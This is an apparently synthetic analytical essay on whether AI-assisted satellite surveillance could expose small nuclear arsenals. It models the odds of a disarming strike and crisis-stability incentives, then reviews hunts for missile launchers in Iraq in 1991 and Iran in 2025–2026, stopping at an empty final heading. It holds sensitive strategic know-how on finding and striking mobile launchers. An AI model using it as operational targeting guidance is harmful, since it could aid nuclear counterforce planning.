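# AI-assisted surveillance and the survival of small nuclear arsenals

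## How nuclear forces survive an attack, and the sensors that look for them

Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons must consider that an enemy might try to destroy its weapons in a surprise attack. A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Nuclear deterrence rests largely on this capability, because an attacker gains little by striking first if retaliation follows anyway. A large arsenal gets some protection from its size, but states with small arsenals rely more on hiding or moving their weapons. Researchers increasingly study whether artificial intelligence (AI), using data from satellites and other sensors, could remove that protection. The question is partly technical, about whether such a search would work, and partly political, because a government that fears its weapons can be found may build more of them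 or prepare to fire them sooner, even if the search would fail.

Survivability is the likelihood that enough of a nuclear force outlasts an attack to retaliate. How much is enough depends on what losses the attacker would accept. Counterforce means attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces, not its cities. The extreme case is a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy all or nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. A government convinced that nuclear war was coming anyway might attack with the lesser aim of damage limitation, which means reducing the harm the opponent's weapons could do. It could count the attack a success even if several weapons got through. A surveillance system may therefore be good enough to tempt a government that aims at damage limitation but still fall far short of what a disarming strike would need.

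### The nine arsenals

The standard public estimates come from a small group of researchers at the Federation of American Scientists and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives the figures below for January 2026. The stockpile excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

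| State | Warheads in stockpile | Of these, deployed | Main basing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silo and road-mobile missiles, missile submarines, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Silo missiles, missile submarines, bombers |
| China | 620 | 34 | Silo and road-mobile missiles, missile submarines, a few bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | Missile submarines, fighter aircraft |
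| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | Missile submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, a few missile submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly cruise missiles on submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles |

Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the 9,745 stockpiled warheads. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but even with 1,000 warheads in 2030 it would be about a quarter the size of either the Russian or the US stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

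In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) call several of the estimates highly uncertain. Their table lists no deployed Indian warheads, while the SIPRI table lists 12. According to a footnote, one Indian submarine may occasionally carry a small number.

The number of deployed warheads matters as much for survivability as the size of the stockpile. Pakistan and Israel are thought to store all their warheads separately from their launchers, and China and India nearly all of theirs. This lowers the risk of accident or unauthorised use. But in a crisis, these states would have to bring warheads and missiles together before dispersal could protect a usable weapon, and until then the storage sites would also be targets.

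### Five ways to protect a force

Hardening is the simplest way to protect nuclear forces. A missile silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground, and an attacker has to land a warhead close to it to destroy the missile inside. Nobody can keep a silo field secret for long, so silos depend on their concrete and on the attacker's inaccuracy for protection.

Having many targets protects an arsenal by using up the attacker's warheads, since each target needs at least one. This too can work when every location is known, although it often depends partly on secrecy. SIPRI estimates that China has 320 silo launchers for one type of missile but only 150 warheads for them. An attacker who cannot tell which silos hold armed missiles has to strike them all. Outside analysts have the same difficulty. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) can follow silo construction in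 commercial satellite images, but they can reproduce the Pentagon's total for China only by assuming that up to 160 warheads belong to the new silos. Missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads weaken this protection, because one missile can threaten several silos.

Quick launch gets missiles out of their silos before an attack lands. Under launch on warning, a state fires once it detects an incoming attack. This leaves little time even for the United States, the country best equipped to do it. American doctrine requires independent evidence from infrared satellites, which detect the launch, and radars, which detect the warheads. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that the president must give the order at least nine minutes before the first warhead arrives if all the silo missiles are to escape. In the Russian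 attack they work through, that leaves about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmation. Quick launch works without hiding the weapons, but it requires reliable warning and warheads already on the missiles, so a force that keeps its warheads in storage cannot use it. A state that relies on it also risks responding to an attack that never happened.

Concealment and movement protect a weapon only while the attacker doesn't know where it is. Concealment includes tunnels, sheds, camouflage and decoys. The weapons that rely on movement include mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry, raise and fire missiles; missile submarines, which carry nuclear ballistic missiles and spend their patrols under water; and bombers that scatter to other airfields in a crisis. Such weapons have little other protection. A mobile launcher, for example, is a large truck that a nuclear explosion some distance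 away can wreck.

Mobile forces are also easiest to find before they leave their bases. Fetter and Sankaran note that an attacker doesn't have to track them continuously to threaten them. If its satellites can show launchers or submarines preparing to leave, the attacker may see a brief chance to strike before they scatter. That is bad for crisis stability, which means that neither side gains by striking first. Britain addresses this by keeping at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. Kristensen and Korda estimate that this submarine carries about 40 warheads, so British retaliation after a surprise attack could depend on a single submarine staying hidden.

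### What the sensors can and cannot record

Optical satellites take photographs, which are the easiest evidence for a person to read. The satellites have also become cheap. Planet, an American company, operates 21 that cost less than $5 million each, resolve details half a metre across and together pass over a given target about six times a day. Weather and darkness limit what they can see. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that conditions over land are usable for about 30% of all hours. Using hourly weather records from 2021 for four American submarine and bomber bases, they found that a satellite could have photographed all four at the same time in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. They conclude that even continuous optical coverage should not pose a significant threat to a nuclear force. This seems right for a strike that needs every target in view at once, at least for a large country, but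 a single clear photograph of an empty garrison may still be very useful.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. The satellite sends out pulses and records the echoes as it travels, which lets it produce images as detailed as those from a much larger antenna. ICEYE, a Finnish company, builds 85-kilogram SAR satellites that resolve details down to a quarter of a metre. The radar can either sweep a wide area coarsely or hold its beam on one spot and image it finely. It cannot image the inside of a tunnel, and a vehicle that moves during the exposure appears blurred or in the wrong place. Revisit time, the gap between one look at a place and the next, depends on how many satellites the owner can afford.

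Ground moving target indication (GMTI), a kind of radar processing that detects moving vehicles by the frequency shift of their echoes, fills part of that gap. It is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed produces a shift many times larger than a truck's, though Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected passenger cars moving at as little as 8 kilometres an hour. GMTI cannot detect a launcher once it parks, and it provides little information about what kind of vehicle is moving.

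Signals interception collects radio and radar emissions. Several satellites that receive the same transmission can locate its source in any weather, without an image. The method works only if the target transmits, so crews can use landlines, send very short bursts or change frequencies. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly cheap to set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one. Generative AI could help the hiding side by supplying the decoys with convincing traffic.

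Finding submarines takes a different approach, because sea water stops light and most radio waves within a short distance, while sound travels far. Hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed or towed behind ships and submarines pick up the noise of machinery and propellers. Their range varies enormously because layers of warmer and colder water bend the sound and other shipping drowns it out, and a quiet boat moving slowly may pass undetected. Radar satellites are sometimes proposed as an alternative because a moving submarine raises small waves at the surface. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast boat makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar might pick up if its operators already knew where to point it, but a boat at a depth of 100 metres moving at 5 knots makes none that a radar could detect.

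### From detection to a destroyed weapon

An attacker has to complete six steps for each weapon it wants to destroy: detect, identify, track, decide, strike and confirm. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 53% of the time.

AI can detect a weapon only if a sensor has recorded some trace of it. If cloud covered the camera's view, the launcher was in a tunnel, or the satellite was over another continent, later processing cannot recover the launcher. Software can find a faint trace that a tired analyst would have missed, which is a real gain. It can also use past movements and the road network to predict where an undetected launcher probably is, but a crew can make the prediction unreliable by changing its habits.

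When an observation is missing, AI can help to get the next one. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American outlet on national security, describes a cycle in which radar satellites watch wide areas, software compares each pass with earlier ones and flags changes, and the system then directs an optical satellite to look more closely. It argues that such combinations threaten to make mobile missiles less survivable. The piece offers no measurements, so it is better evidence of what people expect than of what anyone has achieved. The mechanism is plausible enough, though, because a constellation can make only a limited number of observations, and software that chooses them well gets more out of the same satellites.

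Identification is the most obvious use for AI, because a constellation produces far more images than people can examine. Engineers train a neural network on a large set of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels, and then run it on new pictures. To find launchers, the network would have to pick out a few real ones from many vehicles of similar shape across a wide area. The US military's Project Maven, which began in 2017, applied the same idea to drone footage from Iraq and Syria. Software can also combine sources, for example by checking whether a radar echo, a radio transmission and a photograph belong to the same vehicle.

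Better sorting only helps if the objects look different in the images. The Cipher Brief piece may therefore overstate how well optical satellites can settle whether an object is a launcher, a supply vehicle or a decoy. According to Fetter and Sankaran, Soviet engineers in the 1980s worked on an intercontinental missile and launcher in a vehicle that looked just like a common semi-trailer truck from the outside and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even in the sharpest satellite image, it would have looked the same as the hundreds of thousands of ordinary trucks on Soviet roads. Recognition software also makes errors of its own, including false alarms, in which it reports an ordinary object as a target.

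Mobile launchers are harder to track when sensors have a longer revisit time, the interval between looks at the same area. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the revisit time is half an hour, it may be anywhere within 20 kilometres in either direction on a single road. If it can go anywhere, the search area is a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres, and doubling the interval makes that area four times as large. AI can help to decide whether the vehicle in the second image is the one from the first, but it can only guess where the vehicle went in between.

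The decision to attack falls to a political leader, who would have to believe that the surveillance picture was right for nearly every weapon at the same moment. Software may assemble that picture faster, but launchers can still move while the leader deliberates. Kristensen and Korda report the common assumption that AI in nuclear command systems is used mainly for support work, such as maintenance and routine monitoring, and is not used for launch authority or targeting. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to check.

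An attacker that has located a mobile launcher still has to get a weapon to it, and the launcher can move in the meantime. Long-range ballistic missiles fly for 20 to 40 minutes, and cruise missiles would need hours to reach strategic targets inside Russia or China, though flight times between neighbours are much shorter. A launcher that leaves as the missile takes off may be 20 kilometres away when the missile lands. The attacker could strike every place the launcher might have reached. By Fetter and Sankaran's figures, this takes from several to a dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher must keep to one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or leave them. Alternatively, the attacker could send new coordinates to the missile in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the link or even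 divert the warhead. Today's ballistic warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. Even with perfect tracking, therefore, an attacker would need either a very large number of warheads or a new kind of missile.

Confirmation means finding out, in time to strike again, whether the strike worked. American satellites carry sensors that locate a nuclear explosion and measure its force, but these don't show whether a launcher was there. To learn that, an attacker has to look at the site again through dust and smoke, and a wrecked decoy may look much like a wrecked launcher.

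## Why a small arsenal has more to fear from being found

A disarming strike must destroy every weapon, so the attacker's chance of success falls as the number of weapons grows. Suppose an attacker has a probability k of completing every step from detection to destruction against any one mobile launcher, and that the outcome for each launcher is independent of the others. The probability of destroying all n launchers is then k^n. The table shows this probability for two notional forces.

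| Chance of destroying each launcher (k) | Chance of destroying all 20 | Average survivors of 20 | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average survivors of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2 | practically nil | 20 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 | less than 0.01% | 10 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 | 13% | 2 |

When k is 95%, the attacker destroys the whole force of 20 about 36% of the time. It almost never destroys the whole force of 200, and at least five of the 200 survive in 97% of attempts. A modest improvement in surveillance is also more dangerous for the owner of the small force. If k rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of losing all 20 goes from about one in eight to more than four in five.

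In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) made a similar calculation for a state that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, assuming that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker would need just over 200 missiles to cut a force of 200 below the safe level, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800. The number needed per target rises because the attacker can't see which missiles it has already destroyed and has to keep firing at all of them. If surveillance showed which targets remained, the attacker would need only about two missiles for each one it destroyed. About 1,400 would then be enough against the force of 800, provided the defender didn't launch its surviving missiles between salvos.

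An attacker can also devote more resources to each weapon in a small arsenal. Bunn and Tsipis (1983) estimated in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* that Soviet planners could not be confident of destroying much more than half of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union also had 100 missiles that each carried a single large warhead, which were far too few to attack 1,000 silos but enough to aim one at each of the 100 silos proposed for a new missile, the MX. With better guidance, and with a smaller warhead following each large one, they would have destroyed 77% of the MX force even if conditions went against the attacker. Satellites are limited in the same way, and a constellation can look at each launcher more often if there are 20 than if there are 200.

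Any missiles that survive must then get past the attacker's defences. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the number of US interceptors at 44 and each one's chance of hitting at 55%. If misses were independent, four interceptors would stop a single warhead about 96% of the time. Against ten warheads, with four interceptors assigned to each, at least one warhead would get through about a third of the time.

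### Shared failures and shared exposures

Having more launchers protects a force only to the extent that each one's survival is independent of the others'. If either all the launchers survived or all were destroyed, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying one would have the same chance of destroying 20 or 200. In real forces, the launchers' fates are partly linked, because one army trains all the crews and one set of sensors and software searches for them.

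Bunn and Tsipis used missile accuracy to explain the difference. If aiming errors vary at random, an attack with 2,000 warheads amounts to 2,000 separate trials, and the result will be close to the average. An error that all the warheads share, such as a wrong position for a whole silo field, makes the attack a single trial. In their calculations, an attack that would otherwise destroy 72% of the silos destroys 50% if the warheads land, on average, about 280 metres to one side of their targets.

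A failure that affects the whole attack at once helps the defender. Suppose the attacker normally has a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, but there is a 10% chance that half of them survive because of a shared failure, such as a type of decoy that fools the recognition software or the loss of the satellite link that carries targeting data. The chance of destroying all 20 drops only from 36% to 32%. But the attacker now has a 10% chance of facing about ten surviving launchers when it expected one, which would be almost impossible if failures were independent. Better tracking of individual launchers doesn't remove this risk, so even an attacker that never missed in normal conditions would have at most a 90% chance of destroying all 20.

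Checking one source against another helps only if the sources tend to make different errors. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), intelligence agencies often require at least two independent kinds of evidence, but sources that look independent may share a systematic error. A system that combines radar images with photographs could have this flaw if its engineers trained both parts on the same mistaken idea of what a launcher looks like.

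A weakness shared by every launcher can greatly increase the chance of losing the whole force. If an attacker has an even chance of destroying each of 20 well-hidden launchers, and the outcomes are independent, it would destroy all 20 about once in a million attempts. But the attacker might have broken the code used to send orders to every crew, or noticed that every launcher travels with the same unusual support vehicle. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it has made such a discovery and can therefore find and destroy them all, the chance of losing the whole force rises to about one in ten. The chance would be about the same for 200 launchers if the attacker had enough weapons.

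An attacker that has broken the defender's code knows it has, and can choose when to attack while the defender still trusts the code. Decoys reverse this advantage because the defender knows which launchers are fake, though it can't be sure they fool the attacker.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A state that thinks its weapons are exposed may want to fire them before it loses them. Knowing this, its opponent may want to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper that later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears really do feed on each other. The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because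 he thinks the other expects him to.

In Schelling's first model, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack by both at 0, and being surprised at −0.5, so both prefer peace. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by accident. With a 20% chance on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait, and each can see that the other will. If both sides calculate this way, worrying about the other's worries does not make an attack more likely while both chances stay below 50%. If either side's chance goes above 50%, the other attacks to forestall it, and both end up attacking.

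In Schelling's second model, each side's fear of attack does increase the other's. Both sides rely on imperfect warning systems, whose operators may mistake bombers for seagulls or seagulls for bombers. With a given system, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will generally tell its operators to act on weaker evidence. This raises the chance that it will launch by mistake, which gives its opponent a reason to do the same. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but together they put both sides in more danger. Schelling found that if both sides were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical warning systems, the best bargain would be to have no warning systems at all. Such a bargain would be hard to enforce, because neither side can observe the other's instructions to its operators.

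### How much fear is enough to fire first

A government's willingness to fire first depends on what it expects to lose by firing and by waiting. If peace counts as zero loss, firing first brings a loss of L1, and being struck first brings a larger loss, L2. A government that holds its fire and puts the chance of an attack at p has an expected loss of p × L2. Firing first looks better when p × L2 is greater than L1, or when p is greater than L1/L2. If L1 is 60 and L2 is 100, the threshold is a 60% chance of attack.

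Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, set out a more general version and called the threshold the "critical risk". He used it to criticise the idea of placing American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy the missiles, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would do great damage in an American first strike. They would therefore increase the Soviet L2, lower the Soviet threshold and give Moscow more reason to expect an attack. A small state's exposed launchers can likewise give a rival more reason to expect an attack, because weapons that can't survive an attack are useful mainly to a government that fires first.

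Better surveillance lowers the stronger side's L1, its expected loss if it strikes first. Suppose a large nuclear power has a 95% chance of destroying each of an opponent's 20 launchers. If it measures its losses by the number of missiles the opponent can still fire, it loses 20 if it is struck first and an average of one if it strikes first, so its threshold for striking first is only 5%. A government that considers one nuclear explosion in a city almost as bad as 20 would focus instead on the 64% chance that at least one launcher survives, and its threshold would be 64%. Against 200 launchers, its threshold would be almost 100%, while the first government's would still be 5%. These thresholds leave out the other harm from starting a nuclear war, which would raise them. But a small arsenal depends more than a large one on its opponent's horror of even a single explosion.

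The weaker side, by contrast, can expect devastation from a much larger arsenal whether it fires first or second, so L1 is close to L2 and its threshold is close to 100%. Exposed weapons lower that threshold only if firing first would spare it some loss. Its leaders might believe, for example, that early use against ports or air bases would stop an invasion. The argument that a state must use its weapons or lose them is therefore incomplete, because using them may not prevent any other loss.

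In a serious crisis, it may be wrong to count peace as a loss of zero. Ellsberg lists defeat in a limited war, the loss of allies and domestic uprisings among what could make holding fire less attractive. If peace already meant a loss of 40, the threshold in the example above would fall from 60% to (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or about 33%.

The model also leaves out the option to wait and decide later. A government can usually spend a day dispersing its launchers, looking for better information, negotiating or giving way. By waiting it accepts the risk of an attack on that day only, and it can still fire the next day if its weapons survive. Much of the danger of being found is that a government may feel it can't wait, as it could if its weapons were still hidden.

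More elaborate models support some scepticism about the simple threshold. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified conditions under which neither side ever attacks, even though striking first has an advantage, and argued that the usual reasoning overemphasises that advantage. Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, found that the solution can switch from restraint to a pre-emptive strike depending on the structure of the game and the values assigned to the outcomes. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, found a benefit in instability, because conventional war becomes much less likely when each side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. That finding is less reassuring in a crisis where conventional fighting has already begun.

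### What a state does when it fears exposure

Every quantity in these calculations is an estimate, and the weaker side can't estimate k well. It can count the satellites overhead, but it can't inspect secret sensors, measure the error rate of the recognition software or be sure that its codes are safe. Software is especially hard to judge because an update may improve it without any visible change in the satellites. Fetter and Sankaran note that the United States and China are building constellations mainly to support conventional operations, but that these may still make rivals fear for their nuclear forces. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that merely believing a rival's future AI would bring complete military dominance gives a state an incentive for preventive war, particularly if the rival can't credibly promise not to use that power.

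Fear of exposure can damage crisis stability by making it more attractive to strike first or launch early. It can also damage arms-race stability, which Loss (2019) defines in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* as the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force.

Dispersing launchers makes them harder to find, but it may also look like preparation for an attack, especially if the state has to bring its warheads out of storage first. A move meant to make the weaker side safer can therefore raise the opponent's estimate of p.

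A government that expects to lose its leaders or its communications early in a war can delegate launch authority to commanders in the field. Killing the leaders would then no longer prevent retaliation, but more people could start a nuclear war, and with less information. Strategists describe a conflict between wanting weapons to always work when ordered and wanting them never to work otherwise. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains that weapons kept ready to fire at a moment's notice are more likely to go off inadvertently, while weapons that are disconnected and heavily safeguarded are more likely to be destroyed or disabled in a crisis.

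Launch on warning makes a missile's location matter less. But it deters an attack only if the opponent believes that the state would detect a strike and respond, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out. A small state with few radars and no warning satellites of its own may struggle to convince an opponent of this. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* lists training exercises, weather and equipment malfunctions as events that a government could misread as an attack, and any of them could lead to a mistaken launch. If launch on warning carried a 1% chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be about 18%. Most of the risk would probably come during crises, when operators act on weaker evidence, as in Schelling's second model.

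Building more launchers also makes a state less likely to lose them all, since the chance of that is k^n. At k = 95%, going from 20 launchers to 40 cuts it from 36% to 13%. Better concealment that reduced k to 90% would do about as much for the original 20. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) similarly concluded that the stability of the American and Soviet arsenals depended more on the types of weapons and how they were based than on total numbers, and that cutting numbers alone might make a first strike more tempting. New launchers can also alarm rivals, who can't easily tell whether they are meant for retaliation or attack and may build more of their own in response.

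### The attacker's doubts

An attacker also has good reasons to hold back. To be 99% sure of destroying all 20 launchers, it would need a k of about 99.95%, and it could never rehearse the whole operation against the real force. Bunn and Tsipis argue that the stakes are so high that a planner would have to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one. Sienkiewicz pointed out that analysts have to assume values for many unknowns before they can calculate anything, and that political leaders considering the use of nuclear weapons can't necessarily rely on the same assumptions. The attacker can't rely on the defender's promises either. The United States had renounced launch on warning when Bunn and Tsipis wrote, but they thought a Soviet planner could have no confidence that it would keep that promise under attack.

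Loss considers this uncertainty the main obstacle to a disarming strike and expects AI to reduce it only marginally. The argument is convincing in ordinary times, when an attacker would be giving up peace for an uncertain result. It is weaker when leaders expect a nuclear attack and want only to limit the damage. Loss thinks AI-assisted surveillance could look "good enough" for that purpose.

The attacker's doubts also do little to reassure the defender, because caution leads the two sides to opposite assumptions. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* simulated Russian strikes on American nuclear forces and deliberately assumed that no Russian missile would malfunction or miss because of a navigation error. This overstates the damage, which is reasonable when testing whether one's own forces would survive, but a Russian planner would be reckless to assume the same. A small state that tests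 its own force this way may conclude that it needs a launch-on-warning policy to guard against an attack that its opponent would never dare to order.

Schelling concluded that a state with no intention of striking first may be better off if its opponent's weapons are safe. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should pay for it. He thought the US Navy had to search hard for ways to detect missile submarines, while hoping that none existed.

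## Hunting missile launchers in war: Iraq in 1991, Iran in 2025 and 2026

No state has tried to destroy another's nuclear missiles in a surprise attack. The closest evidence comes from wars in which air forces hunted mobile launchers carrying conventional missiles. A coalition led by the United States hunted Iraq's launchers for six weeks in 1991 and may not have destroyed any from the air. Israel had much more success against Iran's launchers in June 2025, as did Israel and the United States together in 2026, but estimates of the share of its launchers Iran had left in 2026 range from a third to three-quarters.

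### Iraq in 1991

Iraq fired about 88 modified Scuds at Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. The Scud was a Soviet short-range missile whose range Iraqi engineers had doubled by adding fuel and shrinking the warhead. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), written by civilian and military analysts, is the fullest account of the hunt. It found that American planners had misjudged how Iraq would fight. The planners expected Iraq to fire first from fixed sites, which aircraft could bomb in the opening hours. They expected mobile crews to need several hours to prepare a launch, as Soviet crews did, and to be easy to notice in the meantime. They also expected little trouble from decoys.

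The coalition bombed Iraq's fixed launchers first, but Iraq never used them and kept its mobile launchers hidden. Many of the mobile launchers, perhaps most, had left their bases by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the war. American analysts noticed vehicles disappearing a few at a time but couldn't find out where they went. During the war, crews set up much faster than planners had expected, mostly avoided radio and radar transmissions, and drove off within minutes of a launch.

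Coalition aircraft made about 1,460 strikes against Iraq's missile forces. Roughly half hit fixed launch sites or places where a launcher might hide, such as culverts and highway overpasses, and another 30% hit factories and support facilities. Only about 215 strikes, or 15%, targeted what aircrews believed were mobile launchers. Crews on about 1,000 other patrols bombed something else, usually because they had found no launcher. These patrols largely explain why *Scud War, Round Two*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a higher total of 2,493 sorties.

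Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another nine to eleven. Before the war, American intelligence had estimated that Iraq owned about 35. Iraq later declared 19. United Nations teams destroyed ten of these and confirmed that Iraq had destroyed the other nine. The survey team could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the objects the aircraft hit now appear to have been decoys, or tanker trucks and other vehicles and structures that looked like launchers on infrared and radar sensors. UN observers could not tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards.

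Detecting a launch was much easier than finding the launcher. Infrared satellites detected the rocket's heat, as the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* explains, and patrolling aircrews saw 42 launches. But according to The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea*, less than 20% of night sightings led to an attack on the launcher, which would mean eight attacks at most. Over 80% of launches took place in the dark. Even when F-15E strike aircraft crews knew which square mile a missile had come from, they generally couldn't pick out the launcher. The Air Force had found something similar shortly before the war, in trials against a real Scud launcher.

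The hunt may still have reduced the number of launches. The US Department of Defense (1996) credits it with cutting launches from five a day in the first ten days to one a day afterwards. *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment* (Stanley 2006) concludes that the coalition never successfully deterred or interdicted the mobile missiles. Both can be true, because crews that spend more time hiding fire less often even if none are killed. On 25 February, three days before the war ended, a single Scud hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers.

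The coalition had a similar problem with nuclear facilities, most of which couldn't move. Its target list contained two at the start of the war and eight at the end, and American intelligence judged five of the eight destroyed. UN inspectors later found 21 facilities. An attacker with an incomplete list can hit every target on it and still leave most of the programme intact.

The Scud hunt may be a poor guide to nuclear war, because an attacker planning to destroy nuclear weapons would prepare for years. In 1991, commanders initially regarded the Scud as "militarily insignificant", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, and turned to the mobile launchers only four days into the campaign. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green made this argument in 2014, and *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington,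 treats Israel's 2025 campaign as a closer example.

### Iran in June 2025

Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and had smuggled attack drones into the country before the war. It claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, in 12 days and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs Details How Iran's Missile Launches Handed Israel a Strategic Advantage*, which summarises an article by the analysts Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda, gives a higher figure of about half of an estimated 400 mobile launchers.

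Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles and the next ones only tens. *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, from JINSA, an American institute that promotes military cooperation with Israel, reports that Iran's rate of fire fell by 82% over the first five days. Iran kept many of its launchers in underground bases. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes how weak air defences let Israeli aircraft strike the launchers as they came out and hit the tunnel entrances, which shut in the remaining missiles.

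If the 2025 estimates were right, Iran had roughly 200 to 240 launchers left. The Israeli military put the force at about 500 when the next war began eight months later. Iran may have rebuilt very quickly, or the earlier counts may have been too low. The figures also may not be directly comparable, since the later one includes fixed launchers and Israeli estimates often leave out missiles that can't reach Israel.

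### Iran in 2026

The second war began on 28 February and paused with a ceasefire on 8 April, according to The New Arab's *Battered but not broken* (2026). The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), a reprint from the Financial Times, reports that launcher crews loaded and programmed the missile underground, which could take as little as an hour, then drove out to fire. At a prepared site they could launch within ten minutes. When surveillance made such a site too dangerous, they set up on a roadside or in a field, which could add half an hour. The missile's heat then revealed the position to satellites, which passed the coordinates to drones and aircraft already overhead. Analysts told the newspaper that drones were also catching launchers as they left the tunnels.

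Iran fired as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day and seven on the sixth. The United States reported that launches across the region fell by almost 90% in four days. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thought launcher losses were very likely the reason. He also noted that launches had become less coordinated, which suggests that damage to Iran's command system contributed.

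Early forecasts extrapolated this trend too far. JINSA expected that Iran might lose its ability to fire medium-range missiles at Israel within a few days to a week. The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026) reported on 11 March that Israeli officials expected they would soon have destroyed up to 95% of the launch capability aimed at Israel. Two days later, The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported Bloomberg's finding that the number of launchers had barely changed during a week of intensive bombing. The attackers may have destroyed the easiest targets first.

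Later American estimates of Iran's remaining launchers were higher than early Israeli ones, partly because analysts disagreed about what to count. Ynetnews' *US intelligence* noted that the American figure might include launchers that were buried under rubble but still intact. Repairs may also explain the difference, since an assessment reported by Israel National News found that Iran had restored much of its underground storage. Outsiders also lacked a firm pre-war count, as *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) acknowledged. Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), is a Washington institute that sees a strong case for further strikes.

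| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Launchers left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Outside analysts | 100 to 200 | The Irish Times |
| 11 March | Israeli military | About 160 of 500 | The Algemeiner |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half | Ynetnews |
| April | US intelligence and military officials | 60% | The New Arab |
| After the ceasefire | US intelligence | About 75% of mobile launchers | Israel National News |
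| 26 May | FDD | About half | FDD |

American intelligence estimates aren't independent, because the agencies work for one of the belligerents, but they deserve more weight than most official claims because they contradicted the American government's own account of the war. The head of US Central Command told senators in May that reports of a largely intact missile force were "not accurate" but gave no figure. In June, President Trump said that Iran had 22% of its missiles left, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (2026). *The strategic arsenal US lost in war against Iran* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, said the campaign had not harmed Iran's core capabilities. Outside analysts had trouble checking these claims, partly because the American government had pressed satellite companies to withhold images.

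In November, American intelligence estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, with low confidence even in that range, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Iran had been repairing and building missiles in the meantime, but an attacker this unsure of an arsenal's size could hardly know that it had destroyed all of it.

### The part AI played

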